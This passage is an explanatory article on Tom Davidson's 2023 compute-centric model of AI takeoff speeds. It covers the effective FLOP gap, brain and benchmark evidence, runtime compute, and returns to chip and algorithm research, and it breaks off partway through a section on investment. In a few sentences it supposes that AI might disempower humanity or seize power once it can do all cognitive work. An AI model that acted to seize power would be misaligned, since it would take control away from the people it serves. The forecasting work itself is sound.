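# The 2023 Compute-Centric Model of AI Takeoff and Its Interactive Playground

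## The question behind the model, and how it came to be built

The Full Takeoff Model is an economic simulation of how artificial intelligence might go from doing some of the mental work people are paid for to doing all of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published it in 2023. He wanted to know how many years would pass between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do 100%. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gave a median of about three years across many simulated runs, and the model became known for that figure. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, a tenth took less than ten months to go from 20% to 100%, and another tenth took more than twelve years.

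Forecasters call this kind of transition a "takeoff", and they had argued for years about whether it would be slow or sudden. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two camps. Researchers around Open Philanthropy expected a gradual rise with several competing developers, while those around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, expected an abrupt one. The words "slow" and "fast" were part of the trouble, because progress can be continuous and still be very steep (Alexander compares it to skiing down Mount Everest). So Davidson mostly avoided those words and measured takeoff in years.

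### What takeoff speed measures

To count years he needed a start line and a finish line, and for those he needed a way of saying how much of the world's mental work an AI can do. Davidson breaks that work into cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. A plumber's day includes several: interpreting what the leak looks and sounds like, choosing a repair, deciding what the hands do next. Tasks count in proportion to what people earned doing them in 2020. The full text of the study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, has the formula:

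weight of a task = total earnings from time spent on it ÷ total earnings from all work

An hour of a surgeon's judgement therefore weighs more than an hour of a cleaner's.

In Davidson's usage, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. Automating a task also requires enough chips to run the AI at scale. If an AI could do half of all cognitive tasks, but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, it would automate almost none of them. Similarly, if people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email only when enough copies can run to write more than a billion comparable emails a day.

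Takeoff speed is the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can readily *perform* about 100% of these tasks, whether as one system or as many specialised ones working together.

Davidson called the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary" but gave reasons for it. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, so the measurement would start too late. World GDP was about $100 trillion, and about half of it went to labour, so 20% corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of added output. Estimates of the AI market at the time ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, from which he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. At 100%, AI could collectively replace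 all human cognitive output, and he thought it could then very likely disempower humanity permanently if it were so inclined. He conceded that the percentage is hard to measure in practice and that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, since new ones keep appearing.

Earlier writers had measured takeoff over different intervals. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, which starts about where Davidson's interval ends. Davidson thought the larger disagreement was about the years before human level, when AI is still worse than people overall but already matters enormously. He guessed that Bostrom's interval would take less than a year.

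Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed a test based on world output instead. Takeoff is slow on this test if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and, similarly, doubles over eight years before it doubles over two). In a slow takeoff, AI would have a moderately large effect for some years before it had a gigantic one. The *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson counted a ratio of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow, and he expected a couple of the ratios to be 3 or 4.

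For comparison, he calculated past ratios from a long-run dataset by the economist David Roodman. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios from 2 to just under 3, and the five since then were all below 2. A ratio of 4 would thus be higher than any during the industrial revolution, though the research group AI Impacts had found a plausible case of a ratio that high around the invention of agriculture.

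Christiano's version needs no arbitrary start and finish, and it uses GDP, which statisticians already measure. But GDP can lag well behind what AI can do, and physical inputs can hold it back. For example, building a house takes materials, however much thinking AI can do. In Davidson's model, going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might fall well short of doubling world output. He also reported GDP measures, including the time for annual growth to climb from 5% to 20%, but kept the task-based measure as his main one.

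### Capability, impact and the reasons for caring

Because the definition uses the word "could", 20%-to-100% measures *capabilities* takeoff, meaning how quickly AI becomes able to do things. *Impact* takeoff is how quickly the world changes as a result, and it can be slower or faster. Regulation, caution and slow-moving companies might stretch the impact over decades after the capability exists. Or they might keep AI's effects small until a very advanced system overcomes the obstacles all at once, in the worst case by seizing power. Davidson thought impact takeoff was probably more important and harder to forecast. In the post that announced his draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he guessed that if AI stayed aligned with human intentions, deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%, compared with about three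 years for capability. He expected deployment to follow capability closely within AI research, where there are fewer regulators and customers to persuade. This matters because most of the acceleration in the model comes from AI research.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons for a grant-making organisation to want this number, most of them about preparation. A short takeoff leaves less time to respond after the first clear evidence of danger. It also shortens the period in which safety researchers can work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, a period Davidson expected to be especially productive. And it gives a leading developer's advances less time to spread, which makes power more likely to end up with one or a few actors.

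### What Bio Anchors supplied and what it left out

Davidson built on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors (short for "biological anchors"). The general method was older. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg had all predicted human-level AI by asking when computers would match the human brain's operations per second. (In 1988 Moravec predicted this for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.) Cotra asked how much computation it would take to *train* such a system, meaning to produce it from data, and allowed for algorithms improving in the meantime. Her median date was 2050.

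Her model has three parts, as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* lays them out. The first is a probability distribution over the computation needed to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, drawn from analogies with brains and evolution and from trends in machine learning. The second is algorithmic progress, which lowers that requirement at a steady exponential rate. The third is the growth of the largest training run, as chips improve and developers spend more. AGI arrives when the rising line meets the falling one. (Cotra's actual target was "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* glosses as AI that drives world output to grow by some 20–30% a year. Davidson treated AGI as a somewhat higher bar.)

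Bio Anchors leaves out AI that helps to build AI. It assumes that algorithms and chips improve on a fixed schedule whoever is doing the research, so a system able to do nine-tenths of an AI laboratory's work would have no effect on when AI could do the last tenth. This simplification is mild if AI goes from feeble to human-level almost overnight, but serious if there are years of capable but incomplete systems in between, and a theory of takeoff has to describe those years.

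Davidson's main addition was a second threshold, the computation needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks. He guessed that this was 10,000 times less than AGI needs. The model interpolates the requirements for the percentages in between. It measures takeoff from the lower threshold, which also determines when AI begins to take over a noticeable share of research, and so when progress begins to speed up.

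To work out how much it speeds up, he borrowed two ideas from economics. One is the semi-endogenous growth model, in which research effort drives progress but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Davidson defended using this model rather than simply extending past trends when he replied to a sceptical reader in the comments on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The two methods give the same prediction if research spending keeps rising at its historical rate, but a trend line will predict too little progress if spending rises faster or AI starts doing the research. He acknowledged that the past relationship between spending and progress might not hold, so he gave the inputs that describe it wide ranges.

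The other borrowed idea is the task-based model of automation, in which output comes from many different tasks and machines take them over a few at a time. As output from the automated tasks becomes plentiful, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on the model's website, cites the work of the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones as an example. Davidson thought his version was perhaps closest to one Robin Hanson wrote in 2000.

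### From draft to report

Davidson is the model's author, but his acknowledgements first thank the researcher Carl Shulman, "especially for introducing many of the core ideas", without specifying which ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, coded the model, ran the simulations and built an interactive website, as it explained in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The code in its public repository, *Full Takeoff Model*, reads inputs from a Google spreadsheet that users can copy and alter. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's announcement. Davidson also thanks many people for feedback, including both Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are the best-known opponents in the debate over takeoff.

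The draft and the website appeared in January 2023, and by 23 January readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were reporting results from their own settings. In March Davidson presented the draft at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, at an event hosted by its acting director, Ben Garfinkel. The recording is on GovAI's page *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Open Philanthropy published the finished report on 27 June 2023.

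Davidson's personal median, which adjusts for what the simulation omits, was three years in both January and June. The simulation's own median is 2.9 years in the June summary and 3.6 in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a trivial difference compared with the range of the runs.

### The arithmetic of effective compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. As of mid-2022, the largest run used roughly 3e24 FLOP, which is a 3 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 3e26 is two OOMs larger than 3e24.

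A raw count of operations misses something, because better algorithms get more out of each one. Davidson therefore measures training runs in effective compute, the number of FLOP that would have produced an equally capable system with 2020 algorithms. He calls the unit the 2020-FLOP. The whole model hangs on one identity:

effective compute in the largest run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

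A rough example uses the chip price in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which is $1 an hour for an Nvidia A100 performing about 1e14 operations a second. At that price, a dollar buys 3.6e17 FLOP and $10 million buys 3.6e24. If algorithms have become twice as efficient since 2020, a $10 million training run counts as 7.2e24 2020-FLOP, the same as if the developer had bought twice as many chips.

The identity is sound as bookkeeping, but it rests on a substantive assumption that some quantity of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 ideas, given a few years for experts to experiment and design the run, and that later discoveries only reduce the amount needed. Someone who thinks AGI needs a kind of algorithm that nobody had in 2020, and that no amount of scale could replace, will not accept FLOP as a measure of the distance to it. The identity also has no term for data, an omission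 Davidson listed among the framework's limitations.

Growth rates in the model are continuous ones. A growth rate of 40% a year means that a quantity grows by a factor of e^0.4 in a year, which is about 1.49, where ordinary annual compounding would give 1.4. The convenience is that when quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(algorithmic efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

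In the report's example, some weaker AI takes 1e30 2020-FLOP to train and AGI takes 1e36, a gap of six OOMs. If spending grows at 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%, the rates add up to 110%. With continuous compounding, effective compute then triples every year (e^1.1 is 3.0), a little under half an OOM, so a millionfold increase takes 12.6 years. Treating these percentages as ordinary annual growth would give nearly fifteen years, so the convention matters when putting numbers into the model.

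In general,

years of takeoff ≈ distance in OOMs ÷ average speed in OOMs per year

The formula is approximate because it measures the time between training the two systems, while Davidson's headline measure also requires enough computing power to run all the copies. He found that this requirement usually makes little difference, except when AGI takes little compute to train, since the world may then have too few chips to deploy it everywhere at once. The average speed is harder to estimate because the three growth rates depend on how much of the research AI is already doing, which changes throughout takeoff.

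## How much more compute full automation needs than partial automation

The distance in that formula is the effective FLOP gap, Davidson's term for the ratio between the compute needed to train AGI and the compute needed to reach his 20% threshold. His best guess is 10,000, or four OOMs, but he found anything from one to eight OOMs plausible. If effective compute grew at a steady pace, takeoff would last eight times as long at the top of that range as at the bottom. The gap affects the model's estimate of takeoff speed more than any other input except the amount of compute AGI requires.

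### The two thresholds

Davidson took the AGI training requirement from Bio Anchors. Cotra's median for transformative AI was 1e35 2020-FLOP, and he added one order of magnitude because he thought AGI would be harder to build, which gives 1e36. Cotra's median estimate was that a human brain performs about 1e24 FLOP in its first billion seconds, or up to about age 32, so a requirement of 1e36 implies that 2020 algorithms would learn about a trillion times less efficiently than a person does. By 2022, Google had already used three times the brain's 1e24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM.

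In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an anonymous reviewer of the draft distrusted this kind of comparison between brains and artificial networks, and would not have been surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% as many synapses. On that view, AGI might be only about one order of magnitude away from the systems that existed at the time, and the gap between partial and full automation would have to be smaller.

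The lower threshold depends on how one counts tasks. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year preparing presentations and spends 40% of their time finding and summarising articles. If AI could readily do that part, $24,000 of their earnings would count towards the percentage of tasks that AI can perform. The same $24,000 would count towards the percentage that AI can automate only once there were enough chips to replace everyone paid to find and summarise articles.

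Earnings are an approximation here. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, a task's weight is the percentage by which GDP would rise if the economy did 1% more of that task, which matches the earnings measure if the economy allocates its resources efficiently. Davidson fixed the weights at their 2020 values because a task tends to lose economic importance once machines do it cheaply, as growing food has, while work that resists automation, such as health care, gains importance. To the objection that new kinds of work will appear after 2020, he suggested treating them as new uses of tasks already on the list, though he conceded that the objection had some force.

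AI had not yet gone from performing 20% of tasks to 100%, so all the evidence about the compute gap was indirect. Davidson gave each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5 and called his conclusions "very tentative".

| Evidence | What Davidson took from it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | Upper limit on the gap | 5 |
| Abilities of 2022 systems | Lower threshold above 1e27, probably above 1e28 | 3 |
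| Differences between domains | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brains | Best guess 2–3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | A smaller gap | 4 |

### Evidence from AI systems

Davidson thinks the system from the 3e24-FLOP training run of 2022 was far below the 20% mark. The gap is therefore at most 11.5 OOMs if AGI needs 1e36 FLOP, and at most 5.5 if it needs only 1e30. A lower requirement leaves a smaller gap, which is one reason people who expect AGI soon should also expect a short takeoff.

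Davidson then tried to tighten the limit. He judged that even a training run of 1e27 would fall short of the 20% mark, based on his use of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and on research into how performance improves with scale. He also extrapolated from revenue. The economic value that AI added seemed to be doubling about every two years, while training runs grew by about one OOM over the same period. The extrapolation generously assumes that the systems of 2022 could readily have added $500 billion a year, or about 1% of what the world pays for labour. Getting from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, and hence a little over four OOMs, so the lower threshold lies above 3e28. (This would cap the gap at 7.5 OOMs. Davidson's summary gives the same cap based on the 3e24 run alone, which looks like a slip.) He had limited confidence in the market estimates, and the value added per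 OOM could well rise as AI improves.

Davidson estimated the gap directly by looking at how much better AI gets at one kind of work as training grows. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-2, and Davidson allowed another factor of three for better algorithms, which puts the two models about 2.5 OOMs apart. His "extremely rough sense" was that once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements of that size, or five OOMs, would let it do all of them. He lowered this to about four OOMs because of Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 DeepMind model. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used, and a better balance gives more performance per FLOP.

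The board game Go is useful here because Elo ratings measure humans and machines on the same scale. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 Elo points below the best player in the world. DeepMind's Go program gained 300 to 700 points from each doubling of training compute, so it would cross that range in four to nine doublings, or one to three OOMs. But an intermediate amateur cannot earn a living at Go, and starting from just below professional level instead halves the distance, to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs.

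The reviewer thought none of this belonged in the calculation, because the gap runs from the economically useful tasks that are easiest for AI to the ones that are hardest. AI had already passed the best humans in some domains before it had started on others, so how quickly it improves within one domain doesn't measure that gap. This objection seems right about Go, which is a single narrow skill. It is weaker against the comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3, since language covers a large part of cognitive work. Davidson acknowledged that both results were too low for the same reason.

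The history of game-playing AI also fits poorly with a small estimate from Go. AI Impacts found that AI took decades to cross the human range in Go, chess and draughts, and Davidson listed this among the best arguments for a slow takeoff. His possible explanations were that investment grew more slowly then, AI was not yet speeding up its own development, and the range among professional players is narrower. He still considered the matter important and unresolved.

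The gap is closer to a measure of how domains differ. Some tasks have plenty of examples to learn from or answers that are easy to check. Others, such as driving, demand very high reliability. AI can therefore be superhuman at one task and useless at another, and the compute needed to automate them may differ widely.

For a number, Davidson turned to the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who had extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT series on a range of language benchmarks. Depending on the curve, the first benchmark passes 90% about four or five OOMs before the last. Davidson made several adjustments:

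- He left out text completion, which is almost the same as what the models practise in training. The gap comes to about four OOMs.
- He took off one OOM for Chinchilla scaling and possible later improvements of that kind, leaving three.
- He added two OOMs because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, which makes them more alike in difficulty than real jobs are. The result is five.

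The first two adjustments have some evidence behind them. The last is a guess, and it supplies two-fifths of the answer.

A second comparison suggests even larger differences. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the computer game StarCraft II, was about the same size as the first GPT model, with 139 million parameters against 117 million. But training AlphaStar took about 2e23 FLOP, while training GPT took about 1e19. AlphaStar learned from the outcomes of its own play, a form of reinforcement learning, which gives a noisier signal than predicting the next word of a text. If some jobs need this kind of training and others don't, that alone would separate them by four OOMs. The reviewer pointed out that the two effects could add up. With four OOMs between the easiest and hardest language tasks and another four for reinforcement learning, the whole gap could exceed eight.

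### Evidence from brains

Comparing human and chimpanzee brains gives smaller estimates. A human brain probably has about three times the computing power of a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allowed another factor of three for better "software". If the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap between partial and full automation, then so is making an AI model ten times larger. Under Chinchilla scaling, training compute grows with the square of model size, because a model twice as large needs twice as many examples and twice the computation for each one. A model ten times larger therefore needs 100 times the training compute, or two OOMs. Comparing the computation each species does while growing up gives one OOM instead, since both learn for about the same length of time.

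Rats have a hundredth as many synapses as humans, so the same reasoning applied to them gives four to six OOMs. This assumes that evolution could have produced rats able to do 20% of human cognitive work if it had selected for that. Davidson thought the idea "not crazy" but found the comparison with chimpanzees more plausible.

For differences among humans he used three studies of brain volume and IQ:

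- Gignac and Bates (2017), in a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.29, and higher ones where the IQ tests were better. Davidson used 0.3 to 0.4, which makes a 10% larger brain worth 4.5 to 6 IQ points.
- Nave and colleagues (2018) studied 13,608 people and found a correlation of 0.25 after allowing for factors such as height and social deprivation. This works out at 4 points.
- A 2019 study of siblings, which controls for family background, found 0.18 within families, or about 3.5 points.

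Davidson settled on 4.5 points. (He later noted that a newer meta-analysis was a little more conservative.) The rest is arithmetic. A brain ten times as large is 24 successive increases of 10%, since 1.1 multiplied by itself 24 times is about 10:

24 increases × 4.5 IQ points ≈ 110 IQ points

He judged that going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would take a worker from less than 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. So a tenfold larger AI model crosses the gap, and by the squaring rule its training takes 100 times the compute:

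10² = 100, or 2 OOMs

Two other choices would shrink the gap further. People with larger brains do not get more years of experience to learn from, so one might count ten times the compute instead of 100 times, which gives a gap of one OOM. Using a narrower IQ range, from 70 to 125, also halves the gap. Both changes together leave half an OOM. The reviewer supported the first change. There is some evidence across species that larger brains take longer to learn, but the reviewer knew of no such evidence among humans. The cross-species evidence is that cats reach a certain stage in understanding hidden objects at two weeks and humans reach it at eight months.

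This calculation is fragile because it treats a correlation as a cause. It also takes a relationship measured among people, whose brain volumes typically differ by about 10%, and applies it to a tenfold difference that no human population contains. Davidson himself called it "extrapolating heroically".

His main reservation was that it understates the gap. AI is far better at some tasks than its general level would suggest, just as a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers that someone with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply mentally. AI will therefore start doing useful work long before it matches even a person with weak general abilities, so the lower threshold will come earlier than the brain comparison implies. For this reason he raised his estimate of the gap from about one OOM to two or three.

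The reviewer pictured tasks on a chart, with the IQ a human needs for each task along the bottom and the task's relative difficulty for machines up the side. Automation has to spread from the bottom left corner to the top right. Evidence from human brains covers only the horizontal distance, so the estimate is a lower bound, and a "potentially extremely loose" one.

### Long tasks and divided jobs

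Horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, is the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This might be about a second of experience for predicting the next word and months for running a business. Training compute rises in proportion to horizon length, so if one-second horizons are enough to automate the first tasks but AGI needs one-year horizons, the gap is at least 7.5 OOMs, because a year has about 30 million seconds. Davidson expected a smaller contrast, closer to ten seconds versus a month, which gives a little over five OOMs. He gave this argument a low weight because people dispute how useful the concept is and because the AI at the lower threshold may also need long horizons. He took it more seriously in scenarios where AGI requires a very large amount of compute.

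The difficulty of dividing a job between people and AI suggests a smaller gap between the compute needed for partial and full automation. Someone preparing a presentation searches for articles, extracts the important points, and plans, writes, checks and delivers the talk. An AI that can write slides from a suitably formatted plan is of little use until someone supplies plans in that format, and reorganising the work around it may be more trouble than it is worth. In that case, AI will do little of the job until it can do nearly all of it.

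The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, every job uses 90 of them, and a firm can start to automate a job only when AI can do 80 of its 90. If AI masters the tasks in random order, a typical job reaches 80 when AI has mastered about 89 of the 100. Automation therefore stays near zero until about that point and is nearly complete soon afterwards.

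The word "readily" strengthens the effect, because firms could reorganise their work to suit a limited AI over decades, but the definition allows only one year. Davidson gave this argument a weight of 4 but did not quantify it, so it is hard to tell how much it changed the total.

### From the evidence to four OOMs

Davidson reached his figure partly by averaging. Using his weights and counting horizon length as 5, the table's five numerical best guesses average 4.2 OOMs. The difficulty of dividing jobs lowers this a little, and he settled on about four, adding that he would not be surprised by one or eight. His best guess falls to two or three OOMs if AGI needs only 1e30 2020-FLOP, because there is less room above the abilities of existing systems, and rises to five or six if AGI needs 1e38 or more.

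The reviewer's strongest criticism is that several of these estimates are lower bounds, which should not be averaged. When several lower bounds apply to the same quantity, the highest one sets the minimum, so the brain comparisons should hardly count once the differences between domains have given a larger figure. Davidson had already raised his estimates from brains to allow for what they leave out, so he was not averaging the raw bounds, but the criticism still suggests that four OOMs is too low. The main consideration on the other side is the difficulty of dividing jobs, which has not been quantified. The evidence therefore supports a gap of several OOMs much better than it supports four in particular.

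If the compute required for AGI stays fixed, widening the gap between partial and full automation lowers the compute required for AI that can do 20% of tasks. Such AI then arrives earlier and has longer to help with research, so AGI also arrives earlier, even though takeoff lasts longer.

### The tasks in between

The simulation also uses the size of the gap to set the training requirement for every other percentage of tasks. It assumes that each additional OOM makes more tasks possible than the one before, and that going from about 1% of tasks to 20% takes half as many OOMs as going from 20% to 100%. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can perform about 1% of tasks at 1e30 2020-FLOP, 20% at 1e32 and 100% at 1e36.

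Davidson thought the first stretch was probably at least as long as the second, but the model makes it shorter to allow combinations of inputs such as an AGI requirement of 1e30 FLOP and a gap of four OOMs. With two equal stretches, those inputs would put the 1% mark at 1e22 FLOP, far below training runs that had already happened. They would also imply that AI in 2022 could add much more than $500 billion a year to the economy, far above its actual revenues. A similar check on the model's random draws lowers the median gap in those runs to 3.3 OOMs. Davidson called the method "pretty hacky", though he suspected the exact shape of the curve matters much less than the width of the gap.

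The curve also stays fixed over time, whereas in reality automating one task can make related tasks easier to automate. For instance, once software handles a company's invoices in a standard format, a less capable AI can handle the payments. Davidson thought a better model would lower the requirement for automating 30% of tasks after AI had spent a few years doing 20%. He expected this change to make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely.

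### Running the AI and letting it think for longer

An AI is trained once but uses compute whenever it runs. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI needs 1e17 2020-FLOP per second to match a human at the most demanding tasks and 1e15 at the 20% mark. (Davidson's summary uses 1e16 for AGI.) The report's two figures are two OOMs apart, compared with four for training. This follows from the squaring rule, by which a tenfold larger model takes 100 times the training compute. Longer horizons would increase training compute without increasing the compute needed to run the finished model.

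At the chip price used earlier, $1 an hour for 1e14 operations a second, 1e17 operations a second costs $1,000 an hour, far more than most people earn. But Davidson also credited AI with a factor of ten over human researchers for thinking faster, three for needing no sleep or leisure, and two for better motivation. Together these make 60, which lowers the cost of one human researcher's output to about $17 an hour before any improvement in chips or algorithms. For producing goods and services, he left out the speed advantage, so the combined factor is six.

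Training AGI takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trains the first one will be able to run many copies. A training run of 1e36 2020-FLOP that lasts four months (about ten million seconds) uses 1e29 2020-FLOP per second. The same chips could then run a trillion AGIs if each needs 1e17 per second, or ten trillion if each needs 1e16. By comparison, only tens of thousands of people were working on the software of leading AI systems when Davidson wrote.

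Davidson pointed out that developers could use this surplus before they had trained AGI. A model often does better with more computation per task, for example by producing many answers and submitting the best. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Andy Jones (2021) trained DeepMind's AlphaZero program on the board game Hex and found that with ten times the training, a program needed 15 times less computation during play to reach the same standard. At that rate, a program with 100 times less training would need 225 times as much computation during play.

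In Davidson's illustration, extra runtime compute substitutes for missing training compute at a rate closer to one for one. A developer trains a model with 1e34 2020-FLOP, 100 times too little for AGI, and runs it on enough chips for 100 billion AGIs. The model might then produce as much as one billion real AGIs would. He thought this kind of substitution could lower the training compute needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more, and including it brought his best-guess date for full automation forward by about five years.

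The reviewer read a draft in which the model had this option switched off, and objected because the results were very sensitive to it and developers would certainly make the trade if they could. Davidson and the reviewer disagreed somewhat about how far the trade could go. Davidson wrote that experiments supported trading a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to allow it almost indefinitely. The reviewer had worked out a theoretical version that stops at about three. The reviewer also thought it possible that a new trick with "chains of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps, would take AI the rest of the way to AGI within a few years.

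Developers have since made longer thinking a standard feature. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and other companies followed in 2025. These models write out long chains of thought before answering, and they do better at mathematics and programming when they can think for longer. That supports the direction of Davidson's assumption, but it does not show how much training compute a given amount of extra thinking can replace. Part of the improvement comes from extra training in how to use the additional time. Also, software can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but it cannot check a business plan in the same way. Producing 100 business plans therefore helps only if the model can tell which is best.

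## Growth in spending, chips and algorithms from human effort alone

Davidson first estimated how long it would take to cross the gap if AI did none of the research, roughly as if developers trained the new systems but used them only for demonstrations. With a gap of four OOMs, he got about eight years. The calculation needs a growth rate for each of the three terms in the effective-compute identity. He could guess directly how fast spending on training would grow, but for chips and algorithms he also needed to know how much progress a given amount of research produces.

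### How research turns into progress

The semi-endogenous growth model answers that question with one equation:

dA/dt = δ × I × A^φ

Here A is the level of the technology (FLOP per dollar, or algorithmic efficiency), I is the research done per year, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) sets how past progress affects further progress. If φ were 1, a fixed number of researchers would improve the technology by the same percentage every year. When φ is below 1, that percentage falls each year because ideas get harder to find.

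Moving the A terms to one side and adding up over time gives, apart from a starting constant,

A^(1−φ) = constant × cumulative research

and therefore

growth of A = r × growth of cumulative research, where r = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

Each time cumulative research doubles, the technology doubles r times. If φ is 0.5, for example, r is 2, so doubling cumulative research makes the technology four times as good. Each doubling of the technology takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, or about 1.41 times in this example.

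Ten people working for one year usually achieve less than one person working for ten years, since they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The model allows for this with a parallelisation penalty, replacing I with I^λ, where λ (lambda) is below 1. If research input grows steadily, the rule becomes

growth of A = r × λ × growth of research input

Past data can only determine the product r × λ, so assuming a stronger penalty requires a higher r to fit the same history. Davidson estimates r without the penalty, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Later authors usually write β for 1 − φ and use r for the ratio λ/β. Their r is the same as Davidson's r × λ, so the two sets of numbers are comparable.

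### The returns to research on chips

For chips, Davidson took inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the same model. He compared this spending with the growth of FLOP per dollar over several periods.

| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
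| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

He used the last row because developers train AI on graphics processors. Dividing 28% by 5.4% gives 5.2. At that value, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes 14% more research than the one before.

Returns were worse after 2008 than before and may keep getting worse. The simulation partly allows for this by lowering r towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches physical limits. Davidson did not investigate how much further current chip designs can improve or what might replace them. He relied on the long-run relationship between research and results, and pointed out that a new kind of chip could equally speed up progress.

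It is also unclear which research to count. The semiconductor industry spent about $70 billion a year on research, but chips also depend on materials science and the rest of electronics, where spending is several times larger. A narrower count would include only research on chips designed for AI, which started from a smaller base and had probably been growing faster. Davidson thought the narrow category was more relevant in the short run and the broad one in the long run. The model uses a single category in between, so it might underestimate progress at first and overestimate it later.

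### The returns to research on algorithms

The evidence on algorithms is much thinner. Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a growth rate of 52% in algorithmic efficiency. For research input, he used a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted researchers publishing in three areas of machine learning and weighted them by the average salary of scientists in their country. After inflation, this input grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs. Dividing 52% by the 20% for computer vision gives about 2.5.

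Davidson then halved this to 1.25. Image recognition researchers get quick, clear feedback, whereas nobody has trained an AGI, and Cotra had argued that people would be less efficient at reducing the cost of something that had never been done. Progress is also likely to be faster in areas that people choose to measure. Cotra had roughly halved the observed rate of progress for such reasons, and Davidson wanted to stay consistent with her. He noted, however, that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so the cost of training AGI might be falling faster than the cost of recognising images.

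So half of the estimate comes from data and half from a judgement about how far the data generalise. The judgement matters because an r of 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster. The data are also imperfect, because the 20% is the growth of annual input, while the rule needs the growth of cumulative input, which was probably lower. Correcting for that would raise r. Davidson let r vary from 0.8 to 5 in the simulation's random runs. With r at 1.25, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 74% more research than the last, compared with 14% for chips.

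### Investment after wake-up

Davidson expected investment to speed up at "wake-up", his term for when investors and governments grasp how much advanced AI could be worth. He put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year and thought that systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars to world output. Once people saw this, he expected them to spend money about as fast as the industry could absorb it. In the simulation, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, well before the 20% mark. Davidson set the growth rates after wake-up by hand, whereas some later models derive investment from what investors stand to gain.

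For spending on chips worldwide he chose 22% a year. Since he expected production rather than demand to be the limit, he looked for cases in which an industry had tried hard to expand:

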